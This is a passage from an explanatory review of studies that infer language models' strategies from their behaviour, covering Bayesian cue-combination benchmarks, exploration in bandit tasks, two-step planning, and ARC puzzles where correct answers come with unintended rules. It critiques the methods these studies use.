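| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.7 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Ma and colleagues' most emphasised example of "a critical dissociation between capability and strategy" is GPT-5 Mini. On the path task, its normalised error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images. If those errors were unbiased and independent, the ideal weight on the image would be about 0.25%. GPT-5 Mini gave the image too much influence, and its efficiency was poor.

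By the paper's own definitions, efficiency is a measure of capability, so GPT-5 Mini did well on one capability measure and badly on another. It also had the highest consistency total of all nine models. Its failure may have been small in absolute terms, because when one source is nearly flawless, efficiency is extremely sensitive to a little interference from the other. Putting just 5% of the weight on the image would have cut its efficiency on that task to about 0.72, while ignoring the image would have given an almost perfect score.

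Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi 4 Multimodal are a better example of a mismatch between capability and strategy. Claude was among the most accurate models and Phi among the less accurate, yet their consistency totals were one point apart. Gemma 3 4B was also inaccurate, but it had a total of 3.4, which Ma and colleagues consider decent.

Llama-4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, had the opposite result to GPT-5 Mini. It did better with text and image together than the supposedly optimal mix of its answers to each alone. Nothing can beat a true optimum, so one of the assumptions must have been false for Llama. Ma and colleagues suspect that it combined the sources in a non-linear way, and a flexible non-linear model did predict its combined answers better than any weighted average. Alternatively, the text may have helped Llama read the image, so that the image-only test underestimated what it could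 get from the picture. Either way, a model that beats the ideal observer isn't working like that particular observer.

### How much the consistency score can show

The consistency score depends only on the direction of each change. A prior weight that rises from 0.20 to 0.21 scores the same as one that rises from 0.20 to 0.50, even if the ideal observer would have gone to 0.50. Ma and colleagues defend this by arguing that the right amount of change depends on the model. A model whose visual estimates are very accurate may need only a slight adjustment when an image gets blurry, and it shouldn't score lower for that.

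They have a point, but chance can easily reverse the direction of a small change. In the line example, for instance, seeing 20 earlier lines instead of 10 should raise an ideal observer's prior weight by less than 0.01 if it already knows how much the lengths vary. To find out how large a change has to be before they can trust its direction, researchers could fit simulated observers with known prior weights, a check called parameter recovery.

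If each of the 15 changes were equally likely to go up or down, a model would still total 5 or more about 15% of the time, and at least one of nine models would probably do so. The totals for Gemma and Phi are therefore weak evidence that either has a Bayesian strategy. A total of 11 or more would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time, which makes GPT-5 Mini's 11.9 much harder to dismiss. But these odds assume the changes are independent, and several share a baseline, so a chance error in one baseline measurement could push several scores in the same direction.

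The score also counts no change as consistent, so a model that never adapts can get the maximum. The shrinking model's prior weight stays at 0.6 in every condition, which would earn it all 15 points. Exact ties should be rare in real models because they are noisy, and scoring ties as zero would fix the problem.

The prompts are harder to defend. Ma and colleagues wanted to find out whether models behave like Bayesian observers without instruction, yet the prompt about noise tells the model to "behave like a Bayesian observer" and to take into account prior and likelihood. This prompt contributes three of the 15 points. A model that relies more on its expectations after reading it may just be following the instruction, which is useful but different from behaving that way unprompted. The prompt giving a range of recent values is less explicit but has a similar weakness, since a model may lean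 towards any number in its prompt. When Ma and colleagues gave a deliberately misleading range, errors generally went up.

The blur and history changes contain no such instructions, so they are better evidence of a spontaneous strategy. But Ma and colleagues describe their analysis as behavioural and say that explaining how a model produces the behaviour would take further work.

### Adding the measures together

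After separating capability from strategy, Ma and colleagues combine them again. They convert each measure to a component and take the average:

- accuracy, A = 1 − normalised error / 2
- efficiency, E = the mean of the two relative efficiencies
- consistency, C = (consistency score + 15) / 30
- BayesBench score = (A + E + C) / 3

Llama-4 Maverick had the highest overall score. Ma and colleagues intend this score to summarise both capability and behaviour, and they also publish its components. But readers who see only the overall score can't tell how a model reached it. A model with components of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.8, and so does one with 0.7, 1.1 and 0.6. The first is accurate and adapts consistently, while the second is less accurate and its score comes mainly from efficient mixing.

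Some useless strategies also do surprisingly well. A program that ignores every input and always answers with the middle of the range, give or take a tiny random amount, gets a BayesBench score of about 0.67. Its normalised error is 1, so A is 0.5. Mixing its text and image answers gives the same answer, so its efficiency is about 1. Its prior weight is always above 0.9, so its consistency score is 0 and C is 0.5.

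Averaging also assumes that more consistency is always better. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* gives a reason to doubt this. In its experiments, language models that updated their beliefs by a learned heuristic often did better on the task than they would have with exact Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule makes the best use of evidence only if the probabilities that go into it are right. The models' probabilities evidently weren't, so the models could do better by departing from the rule.

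### Measuring how far models adapt

Later researchers have measured the size of the adjustment as well as its direction. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) asked six open models that accept text and images to locate a marker on a ruled line. The image showed the marker as a blob with varying amounts of noise, and a sentence gave a range that contained it. They used each model's errors with one source alone to calculate what an ideal observer with equally precise vision would do. This addresses the objection that the right adjustment differs between models.

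All six models gave the image more weight when they should have, but the increase was too small. For every increase of 0.1 in the ideal weight, the models' weights rose by 0.011 to 0.082. All six would have received full marks on a test that checked only whether the weight moved in the right direction.

The choice of ideal observer also made a large difference. Those figures come from an observer that treats every position in the stated range as equally likely, as the sentence implies. If the observer instead assumes a bell curve around the middle of the range, the rise for one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, goes from 0.069 to 0.099, almost a perfect match, even though the model's answers are the same.

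Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. An average weight of 0.3 on the image therefore often meant that a model copied the text on most trials and used the image on the others. Such a model behaves much like the random switcher, so average weights need a second test, as in the vision and touch experiment.

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, directly tested whether models blend conflicting evidence or switch between sources. They gave four small open models questions, each with a passage and an image that supported different answers. For example, the passage might describe a grey sky while the image showed a blue one. They also measured each model's preference when it had only the passage, only the image, or neither.

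Suppose a model starts with no preference between "grey" and "blue". The passage alone makes "grey" eight times as likely as "blue", and the image alone makes "blue" twice as likely as "grey". An ideal observer that treats the two sources as independent would multiply the odds, making "grey" four times as likely as "blue". A model that follows only the more decisive source would make "grey" eight times as likely.

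Barua and colleagues fitted their rules on cases with either the passage or the image degraded, then used them to predict the models' preferences on new questions with both degraded. The rule of following the more decisive source explained 45 to 61% of the variation in preferences. The ideal rule did only slightly better, at 48 to 72%. A blend with a separate adjustable weight for each source explained 69 to 86%. The same weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out parts of the image and used less relevant passages, so the weights weren't specific to one kind of damage.

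The models combined evidence in roughly the form that Bayes' rule prescribes, but with the wrong weights, so Barua and colleagues don't claim that the models are optimal. Their result doesn't contradict the copying that Xie and Alanwar found, because the tasks and models were different. Also, the switching rule that did worse always picks the more decisive source, so a model that switches at random would need a separate test.

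Two of the four models gave images more weight than text but still often followed the text, because the passages usually stated an answer outright and so provided stronger evidence. Someone who counted only how often these models' answers matched the text could have wrongly concluded that they gave more weight to text.

### Newer models

Current models also rely more on evidence when it is more reliable, but this may account for little of what they do. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) showed models pictures that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. Eleven open models were more likely to answer according to the picture when it was clearer, and nearly all were less likely to do so when they had a stronger expectation. Three leading commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, also relied more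 on clearer pictures. But in the open models, clarity and expectation together explained only 3 to 10% of the variation in answers that the statistical model had to predict.

Vankadaru and DuTell also found that shrinking images can make tests with blurred images misleading. Many models shrink a picture before processing it, which removes much of the blur. Three models hardly reacted to blur and noise in the full-size picture, but they reacted clearly when the researchers degraded the picture after shrinking it. A model that seems not to adapt to blur may therefore have received an image with little blur left. BayesBench's blur tests could have the same problem wherever a model shrinks its images.

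Expectations can also come from words, such as the labels on a table's columns. *Variable names provide priors*, by a separate group (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested how five models predict numbers from a few examples with labelled columns. In some tasks, the examples alone couldn't reveal the formula. If mass and speed are equal in every example of kinetic energy, for instance, the numbers don't show which to square, but the labels do. The researchers then added examples that contradicted the labels and measured how far each model stuck with its prior knowledge. As these examples accumulated, the predictions moved closer to them, and four of the five models combined the labels with the examples in a way consistent with Bayesian updating.

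The closest matches with an ideal observer come from a task whose prompt states all the relevant probabilities. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. In some versions, reports from the same source were copies of one another, so the second and third added nothing. In others, all six were independent, and an ideal observer would count them all. If "yes" and "no" start out equally likely and all six independent reports say "yes", the correct probability of "yes" is about 98%, while counting each source only once gives 78%.

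Shao and colleagues then told the models to count each source once, which was bad advice when the reports were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it almost exactly in all 744 cases, and their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. The rule's own average squared distance is the same size, so both models' answers must have been almost perfectly ideal before the instruction. GPT-6 Luna followed the rule in only 165 cases, and its answers got slightly closer to the ideal. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

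Opus and Sol therefore matched the ideal observer under one prompt and a distinctly worse rule under another, given the same evidence. Their ideal answers may have come from working through Bayes' rule with the probabilities in the prompt. In BayesBench, a model had no such figures for its own measurement noise, so it would have had to use the blur or its earlier trials to judge how far to trust what it saw.

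## How can choices reveal a strategy when the rewards are equal?

Psychologists also study strategies by having people choose repeatedly between slot machines whose payoffs they don't know at first. Two players can win the same amount while choosing in different ways. One may deliberately try the less familiar machine, while the other occasionally chooses at random. To tell these strategies apart, researchers examine the order of the choices, usually by fitting a formula that predicts each choice from what the player had seen so far.

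### The bandit task

Researchers call this game a *multi-armed bandit* task, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine. On each round, the player picks one machine and sees only that machine's payoff. Picking the machine with the best average so far is *exploitation*, and picking any other is *exploration*, which usually means a lower payoff now but may help the player find a better machine.

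*Regret* is the reward a player loses by not choosing the best machine every time. If machine A gives 12 points on average and machine B gives 10, a player who picks B in three rounds out of ten has a regret of 6 points. The regret is the same whether those were the first three rounds, when the player may have been testing B, or the last three, when there was little left to gain by testing.

Exploration can be *random*, when choices vary regardless of how much the player knows about each machine, or *directed*, when the player picks a machine because its payoff is uncertain. People do both, and an experiment called the horizon task separates the two. The player sees four payoffs and then gets either one free choice or six. Information from a choice is useful only if more choices follow, so a player who picks the less familiar machine more often with six choices left than with one is using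 directed exploration.

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave this task and six other psychology experiments to 35 language models, and reported each model's behavior as well as its score. Six of the seven best-known models scored above the average person on the horizon task, but five of those six explored less than people did, both randomly and on purpose. Those five did well mainly by exploiting what the first four payoffs showed.

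### A choice rule with three settings

Researchers who want more detail than this fit a *choice rule*. A common one, called softmax, gives each machine a total,

total = Q + φ × S + ρ × R,

and makes the probability of choosing a machine proportional to exp(β × total). Q is the payoff the player expects from the machine, and S is the uncertainty of that estimate, expressed as a standard deviation. R is 1 for the machine the player chose last and 0 for the others. The rule has three settings:

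- β, the *inverse temperature*, controls how strongly the totals decide the choice. A higher β means *less* random choice. At zero, every machine is equally likely.
- φ, the *uncertainty bonus*, measures directed exploration. If it is negative, the player avoids uncertain machines.
- ρ, the *repetition bonus*, measures the tendency to stay with the last machine.

Suppose a player expects 12 points from machine A, with an uncertainty of 1, and 10 points from machine B, with an uncertainty of 3. The player chose A last time.

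| β | φ | ρ | Total for A | Total for B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 10 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 13 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 10 | 62% |

The last two players have the same chance of choosing A, but one has both bonuses and the other chooses more randomly. If both had chosen B last time, the first would choose A 38% of the time, while the second would still choose it 62% of the time. Fitting a model therefore requires many choices made in different circumstances.

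"Random" here only means the rule doesn't predict the choice, so even a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can look random.

### Similar regret, different settings

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted this rule to the choices of people and of six language models, all now well behind the leading ones. Three were basic models, which either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first. The other three were reasoning models, and the researchers varied the amount of reasoning in two of them. The human data came from earlier experiments.

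In the two-armed task, 45 people each played 20 games of ten rounds, with a new pair of machines in every game. Each version of a language model played 300 games. The two machines' average payoffs typically differed by about 11 points, so a player choosing at random would have a regret of about 56 per game. People had a regret of 11.3, or about one wrong choice per game, and the models' regret ranged from 10.9 to 19.7. People picked the machine with the higher average so far 89% of the time, and the models did so 84 to 96% of the time.

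The fitted settings differed far more:

| Player | Regret | β | φ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.3 | 0.44 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.9 | 0.27 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.0 | 0.26 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 0.21 | −0.26 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0 | 0.59 | 3.61 | 4.72 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 14.1 | 0.42 | 2.56 | 4.64 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well as people, but it chose more randomly and showed no directed exploration. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 had nearly equal regret but very different uncertainty bonuses. In the example above, these settings would lead GPT-4o mini to choose the familiar machine 66% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 43% of the time. People would choose it 60% of the time.

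Thinking out loud raised the uncertainty bonus from −0.11 to 1.67 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from −0.22 to 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3. It also raised both models' regret from about 11 to about 16. A ten-round game leaves little time to benefit from exploring, so a more deliberate strategy can easily earn less.

The prompt described each model as "a real human agent", so the models may have made some of their choices by imitating how people play. This complicates the comparison with people.

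### Checking the fit

A fitting program returns a value for every setting even if the player did nothing like what the rule describes. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, therefore recommend several checks. Researchers should compare the rule with plausible alternatives, such as repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, and test them all on choices that weren't used for fitting. On the choices used for fitting, the rule with the most settings will nearly always fit best, and a rule with one setting for every choice would fit perfectly but couldn't predict any new choices.

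Zhang and colleagues predicted each player's choices by fitting the rule to the other players. With β alone, the rule gave DeepSeek-R1's actual choices a typical probability of 70%, and adding the two bonuses raised this to 82%. For GPT-4o mini, the typical probability was 68% with or without the bonuses. The bonuses therefore capture a real pattern in DeepSeek-R1's choices but almost nothing in GPT-4o mini's.

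An alternative rule, in which choices become less random as the player learns more about both machines, did slightly better for DeepSeek-R1, at 85%. Under this rule too, DeepSeek-R1 favoured uncertain machines much more than people did, so that finding doesn't depend on the softmax formula. The result for o3-mini with low reasoning varies with the rule used, since the model explored on purpose slightly more than people did under one rule and about half as much under the other.

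To check parameter recovery, Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 players with an average uncertainty bonus of 0.879 in a longer, four-armed game, and the fit gave 0.872. It recovered the other settings about as accurately. But they chose settings typical of people, and the language models' settings in that game were often far outside this range. Wilson and Collins tested recovery for a simpler rule and found that the fit recovered β well between 1 and 10 and less well outside that range. When β is very high, a player almost always picks the better machine, so doubling β changes hardly any choices.

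*Model recovery* applies the same idea to the choice between rival rules. Researchers simulate players who follow each rule and count how often the comparison picks the right one. For instance, *Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* compares two accounts of how people generalise. The comparison identified the right account for 104 of 120 simulated data sets in one case and 101 of 120 in the other, so even with simulated data it was wrong about one time in seven.

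Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the simulated players follow one of the candidate rules. Real players may follow none of them, a problem known as *misspecification*.

### When the payoffs drift

In the four-armed task, the machines' average payoffs changed over 300 rounds, so a good player had to keep retrying machines that had once given low rewards. Scores differed in this task, with the 31 people averaging 1,509 points of regret and Gemini 2.0 Flash averaging 3,686 when it answered directly. Writing out its reasoning first cut Gemini's regret to 1,504, and DeepSeek-R1 had 1,532. Each model version played only 15 times, so the near-ties with people are uncertain.

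People had an uncertainty bonus of 0.88 in this task. The bonus was negative for every model, between −2.5 and −10.5, even for those that matched people's regret. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models failed to direct their exploration effectively.

The result for an algorithm called UCB is a reason to be careful with that conclusion. UCB explores on purpose by adding a bonus to each machine's average, and the bonus is larger the less often it has tried that machine. Yet when the researchers fitted the rule to UCB in the four-armed task, the fitted uncertainty bonus was −10.

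The likely cause is that the fitted rule and UCB define uncertainty differently. The fitted rule assumes that the player knows the payoffs drift, so a machine becomes more uncertain the longer the player leaves it alone. UCB treats payoffs as fixed. It can leave a machine alone for a long time after a few bad results, which counts as avoiding uncertainty under the fitted rule.

The language models may have assumed, as UCB does, that payoffs were fixed, since their prompt didn't mention drift. Like UCB, they exploited most around round 50 and then less as the payoffs changed, whereas people's exploitation rate stayed fairly steady. The negative bonuses are good evidence that the models neglected machines they hadn't tried recently, but not that they avoided uncertainty itself.

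### Do rules made for people fit machines?

Zhang and colleagues recognise that psychologists developed these rules for people and that the rules may misdescribe machines. They reply that a fit is a projection, which places a player's choices at the nearest point on a few interpretable axes without assuming that the player calculates anything like the formula.

The researchers tested this answer on algorithms whose workings they knew. One of them, ε-greedy, picks a machine at random on a fixed share of rounds and otherwise picks the one with the best average reward. As the researchers raised the random share from 10% to 90%, the fitted β fell steadily from 0.111 to 0.012, as it should when choices become more random.

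The uncertainty bonus did much worse. It went from −4.5 to +27, although ε-greedy doesn't use uncertainty. This is partly because the rule multiplies φ by β, so when β is close to zero, even a slight tendency in the choices produces a very large φ.

The projection reply is therefore sound as long as the names of the axes aren't taken literally. If two players have clearly different fitted settings on the same task, and the fit recovers settings in that range, their choices differ systematically, a difference that their equal regret doesn't show. This doesn't establish that one player tracks uncertainty and the other doesn't, and two players with the same settings could still be running different algorithms.

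Different measures can give different answers about who explores more. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a rule that measures how quickly the randomness in a player's choices fades with experience. By this measure, o3-mini explored too little, although with high reasoning it had a larger uncertainty bonus than people in the two-armed task. Both results could be right if o3-mini tests the machines early and then commits to one too soon.

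### Planning or repeating what paid

A bandit choice has no consequences beyond its payoff, so it can't show whether a player plans ahead. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed the *two-step task* to test for such planning. The task is like choosing between two doors. The left door leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room 30% of the time, and the right door does the reverse. Each room has two slot machines, whose chances of paying out change slowly.

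Suppose a player takes the left door, reaches the blue room by the rarer route, and wins. A player who repeats winning choices will take the left door again, while a planner will take the right door because it usually leads to the blue room. If the player loses instead, the repeater will switch to the right door and the planner will stay with the left. When the player arrives by the common route, both strategies lead to the same choice, so only choices made after a rare route can distinguish them.

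Psychologists call planning *model-based* because it uses a model of the task, meaning the player's knowledge of which door leads where. They call repeating rewarded choices *model-free*. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices reflect both. Researchers usually describe the mixture with a weight w, which runs from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure planning.

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) showed that planners don't win more in the standard version. They simulated players with 11 values of w and a wide range of other settings, and found practically no relation between w and the reward rate.

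The stakes are low because the two doors win almost equally often. If the best machine pays out 60% of the time in the blue room and 50% in the red room, the right door wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% of the time, and the left door wins 53%. A planner who knew these chances exactly would gain only 4 percentage points over someone who always took the worse door.

Kool and colleagues identify five reasons why planners and repeaters earn about the same reward in this task. The machines' chances of paying out are too similar, and they change so slowly that a repeater can keep up. The rare routes often send a planner to the wrong room. Planners and repeaters choose between the machines in the same way once they are in a room, so the choice of door matters less. Finally, a single win or loss is weak evidence of a machine's true chance of paying out. When the researchers redesigned the task so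 that planning earned more reward, people relied on it more.

The standard task still measures strategy well. In the same simulations, planners and repeaters showed clearly different patterns of staying and switching, even though they earned the same rewards.

Coda-Forno and colleagues gave the two-step task to language models and found that the commercial models able to solve it planned at least as much as people, with GPT-4 planning significantly more. They suggest that a high score on this task can serve as a sign of planning. But if rewards in their version worked as they do in the standard task, planning can't have produced the high scores. More capable models may have been better both at planning and at choosing a machine once they were in a room.

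The prompt also affected measured planning. Asking five models to reason step by step raised it by 65%, and asking them to work out the problem's general principles first raised it by 119%. A fitted w therefore describes a model under a particular prompt.

CogBench also includes a simpler case, a game in which the player pumps up a balloon to earn more but loses everything if it bursts. Two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, one tuned for chat, scored the same but took opposite approaches to risk. Models in this game tended to risk either nothing or everything, and both extremes score poorly.

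### Near-optimal players that don't choose like people

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with 360 people on three psychology tasks. In one of them, the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks offer large rewards, but heavy penalties make them worse in the long run. The other two, C and D, are equally good, but C has frequent small penalties and D has rarer, larger ones.

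All five models outscored people. In the last ten rounds, people drew about equally from decks C and D, which have the same average reward. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured D, while o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 favoured C. Favouring one of these decks doesn't change the average score, so the score can't show the preference, but the draws show it without a fitted rule.

In the second task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and players bet part of their score on the colour of that box. The models nearly always picked the more common colour. People bet about 25% of their score when the boxes were split six to four, and more as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, and had the highest scores.

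Li and colleagues point out that a failure to adjust bets is a marker of cognitive dysfunction in psychiatric patients. But always betting the maximum of 95% also gives the highest expected score. This is risky at six to four, where a player typically wins three rounds in five. After five such rounds, a player who bet 95% each time would have about 2% of the starting score, while one who bet 25% would have gained about 10%. Whether the human pattern or the flat one is better depends on whether the player cares about the average outcome or the typical one.

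In the third task, players sorted cards by a hidden rule that changed without warning. Four of the five models made mostly *perseverative* errors, which come from sticking to the old rule, while people made mostly other errors. This difference is weaker evidence about strategy, because even a perfect player can't avoid a perseverative error when the rule changes. Players who make few errors overall will therefore tend to have a high share of perseverative errors.

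### Automating the search for choice rules

Comparing rules can only identify the best of those that researchers thought to include. Some researchers now use language models to write new ones. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system in which a language model writes short programs that predict people's choices. DisCo fits each program to the first half of a person's trials and scores it on the second half, with a penalty for extra settings. The language model then writes variations on the best programs.

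Kwon and colleagues tried DisCo on two-step data from 548 people. The standard mixture of planning and repetition scored 255 (lower is better) on people whose data the search hadn't used. Searches that started from this mixture reached 221 on average, and those that started from a rule with no assumptions about the task reached 241. The best program kept the mixture, but also had old values fade over time and players tend to avoid a first choice that had just gone unrewarded.

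The search can also find invalid programs, such as ones that use the choice they are supposed to predict. DisCo normally rejects these, along with programs that use information from later in the game, and it prunes redundant settings. When Kwon and colleagues removed both safeguards from a search that started with pure repetition, the average score improved from 221 to 158. But 18% of the accepted programs gave different predictions when run twice on the same data, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. An earlier system, GeCCo, ended with an invalid program in two out of five runs on each of three tasks.

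On a different task, in which the best of three options changed every 15 trials, DisCo produced a rule that fit better and explained the choices differently. Under the standard rule, people learn at different speeds from good and bad outcomes. Under the new rule, they learn at a single speed, and the values of unchosen options fade. If the new rule is right, the longer people have left an option alone, the slower they should be to return to it once it becomes the best. An experiment could test this directly.

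## Does a correct answer show that the model found the intended rule?

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred a model's strategy from its answers or choices. They can also ask the model to state its rule along with its answer, and check whether it matches the one the test's designers intended. Studies that did this with coloured-grid puzzles found that models often gave the right answer but stated an unintended rule. Models also sometimes stated the intended rule but gave a wrong answer.

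### The puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, called demonstrations. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), every puzzle has a different rule, and solving it takes only ideas that children usually have before age four, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

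People see the grids as pictures. Models usually get them as text, with a digit for each colour, so a row with a blue, a black and a red square becomes "1 0 2". The digits are only labels, so red (2) isn't meant to be "more" than blue (1).

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88% on ARC puzzles, a result Chollet called "a genuine breakthrough". But ARC scores only the final grid, and a solver can get one grid right without grasping the idea behind it. Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, tested a program that had solved a puzzle in which every object moves to a red boundary. The program solved 8% of the new puzzles they gave it about boundaries.

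Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, tested ideas more thoroughly with a simpler set of puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 problems. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects with the same shape, and in another, only the lines that run in the same direction. A solver that gets most of a group right probably has the general idea, although Moskvichev and colleagues found that a few puzzles allowed shortcuts or had more than one reasonable answer.

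### Intended and unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave the 480 problems to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, all of which newer models have since overtaken. For each problem, a model had to return both a grid and the rule in words. The researchers then sorted the rules into three classes:

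- A *correct-intended* rule fits the demonstrations and uses the idea the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
- An *incorrect* rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

These labels depend on the demonstrations, not the test grid, so a correct-unintended rule can give a wrong answer and an incorrect rule can give a right one by luck.

In one puzzle, each grid contains several coloured objects, and the top and bottom ones disappear. One person wrote, "Simply remove the top object and the bottom object only." Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between, which is also the intended rule.

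Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes from smallest to largest, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This happened to fit every demonstration, so the researchers classed the rule as correct-unintended, although Gemini's output grid was wrong. The rule uses the colour numbers as quantities, so a blue shape comes before a red one of the same size because 1 is less than 2, an order nobody would see by looking at a picture.

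o3 proposed removing all the smallest objects. This didn't fit all the demonstrations, so its rule was incorrect.

In that puzzle, Gemini's wrong grid gave some sign that its rule was wrong. In a second puzzle, the intended answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and take the second. This rule fits the demonstrations and produced the correct grid, so the grid gave no sign that the rule didn't use the colour's position in the row.

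### Right answers from other rules

The table shows the results when the models received text and could run Python code. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
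| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people, and it scored 77.1% without Python. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

The human figures come from Moskvichev and colleagues' original experiment, and the 73% counts only first attempts. The researchers asked participants for their rule only after a correct answer, and nearly a fifth of the replies were missing or too vague to classify. Excluding these replies raises the human figure from 7% to about 9%. If all of them came from people who had used an unintended or incorrect rule, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the size of the gap between people and o3 is uncertain.

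The model o3 produced both the intended grid and the intended rule on 55% of problems. People did so on 54% if every unclassified rule counts as unintended, and on about 67% if the unclassified rules were intended as often as the classified ones.

Combining the percentages for correct and incorrect grids also shows how often each kind of rule came with a correct grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its grid was right 96% of the time. When it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations, its grid was right only 55% of the time. Gemini's figures were almost the same, at 95% and 54%. Checking the test grids therefore caught nearly half of the unintended rules, and a model that found the intended rule more often would probably have scored higher.

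### Right rules with wrong answers

When the models saw the puzzles as images, accuracy fell sharply. Even with Python, o3 produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the problems, Claude for 6.9% and Gemini for 5.8%. All three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid: o3 for 40.0% of the problems, Claude for 14.4% and Gemini for 23.5%. In about half the cases where o3 found the intended rule, it got the grid wrong.

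Many of these failures came from misreading the picture. The models often got the grid size wrong, put an object slightly out of place or mixed up colours. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

The accuracy scores thus exaggerate how much worse o3 understood the rules when it worked from images. Its accuracy was 46 points lower with images than with text, but the share of problems for which it stated the intended rule fell only 17 points, from 57% to 40%. Misreading may also explain part of that 17-point gap, since a model that misreads the grid is unlikely to find the right rule.

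Even with text, formatting errors can lower a score. Claude's accuracy without Python was 60%, but it would have been 73% if the researchers had accepted grids in the wrong format, such as ones with extra brackets or commas.

### Can the labels be trusted?

Sorting rules takes judgement, so one researcher labelled each rule, a second reviewed the label, and the team discussed doubtful cases. To check reliability, four people independently labelled 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 84.8% of the rules. Because there are only a few labels, people would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.70, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

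Random disagreement of this size couldn't easily turn 9% into 27%, but a consistent bias would be harder to detect. The models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and indices, while people's rules more often mentioned objects and shapes. An annotator might therefore guess whether a model or a person wrote a rule, or treat technical wording as a sign that the rule was unintended.

The stated rule also has to match what the model did. Beger and colleagues found that the rule described the accompanying grid in 92 to 98% of cases, including cases where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules useful evidence, but a model could still have produced its grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it, a problem that also affects reasoning text.

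### Would people use the digits too?

People saw pictures, while the models in the main comparison saw digits. Perhaps people given rows of digits would also sort them by size, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that earlier claims about humanlike abstraction in models rested on scores from this same digit format, and that their study shows why such scores aren't enough.

This reply is a sound objection to inferring humanlike abstraction from the score alone. It doesn't show that models are less likely than people to find the intended rule, because people and models were given different formats.

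When o3 got the grid right from an image, its rule was unintended or incorrect 30% of the time, about as often as with text. So the digits in the prompt probably aren't the whole explanation, though o3 may have used Python to turn the images into digits first.

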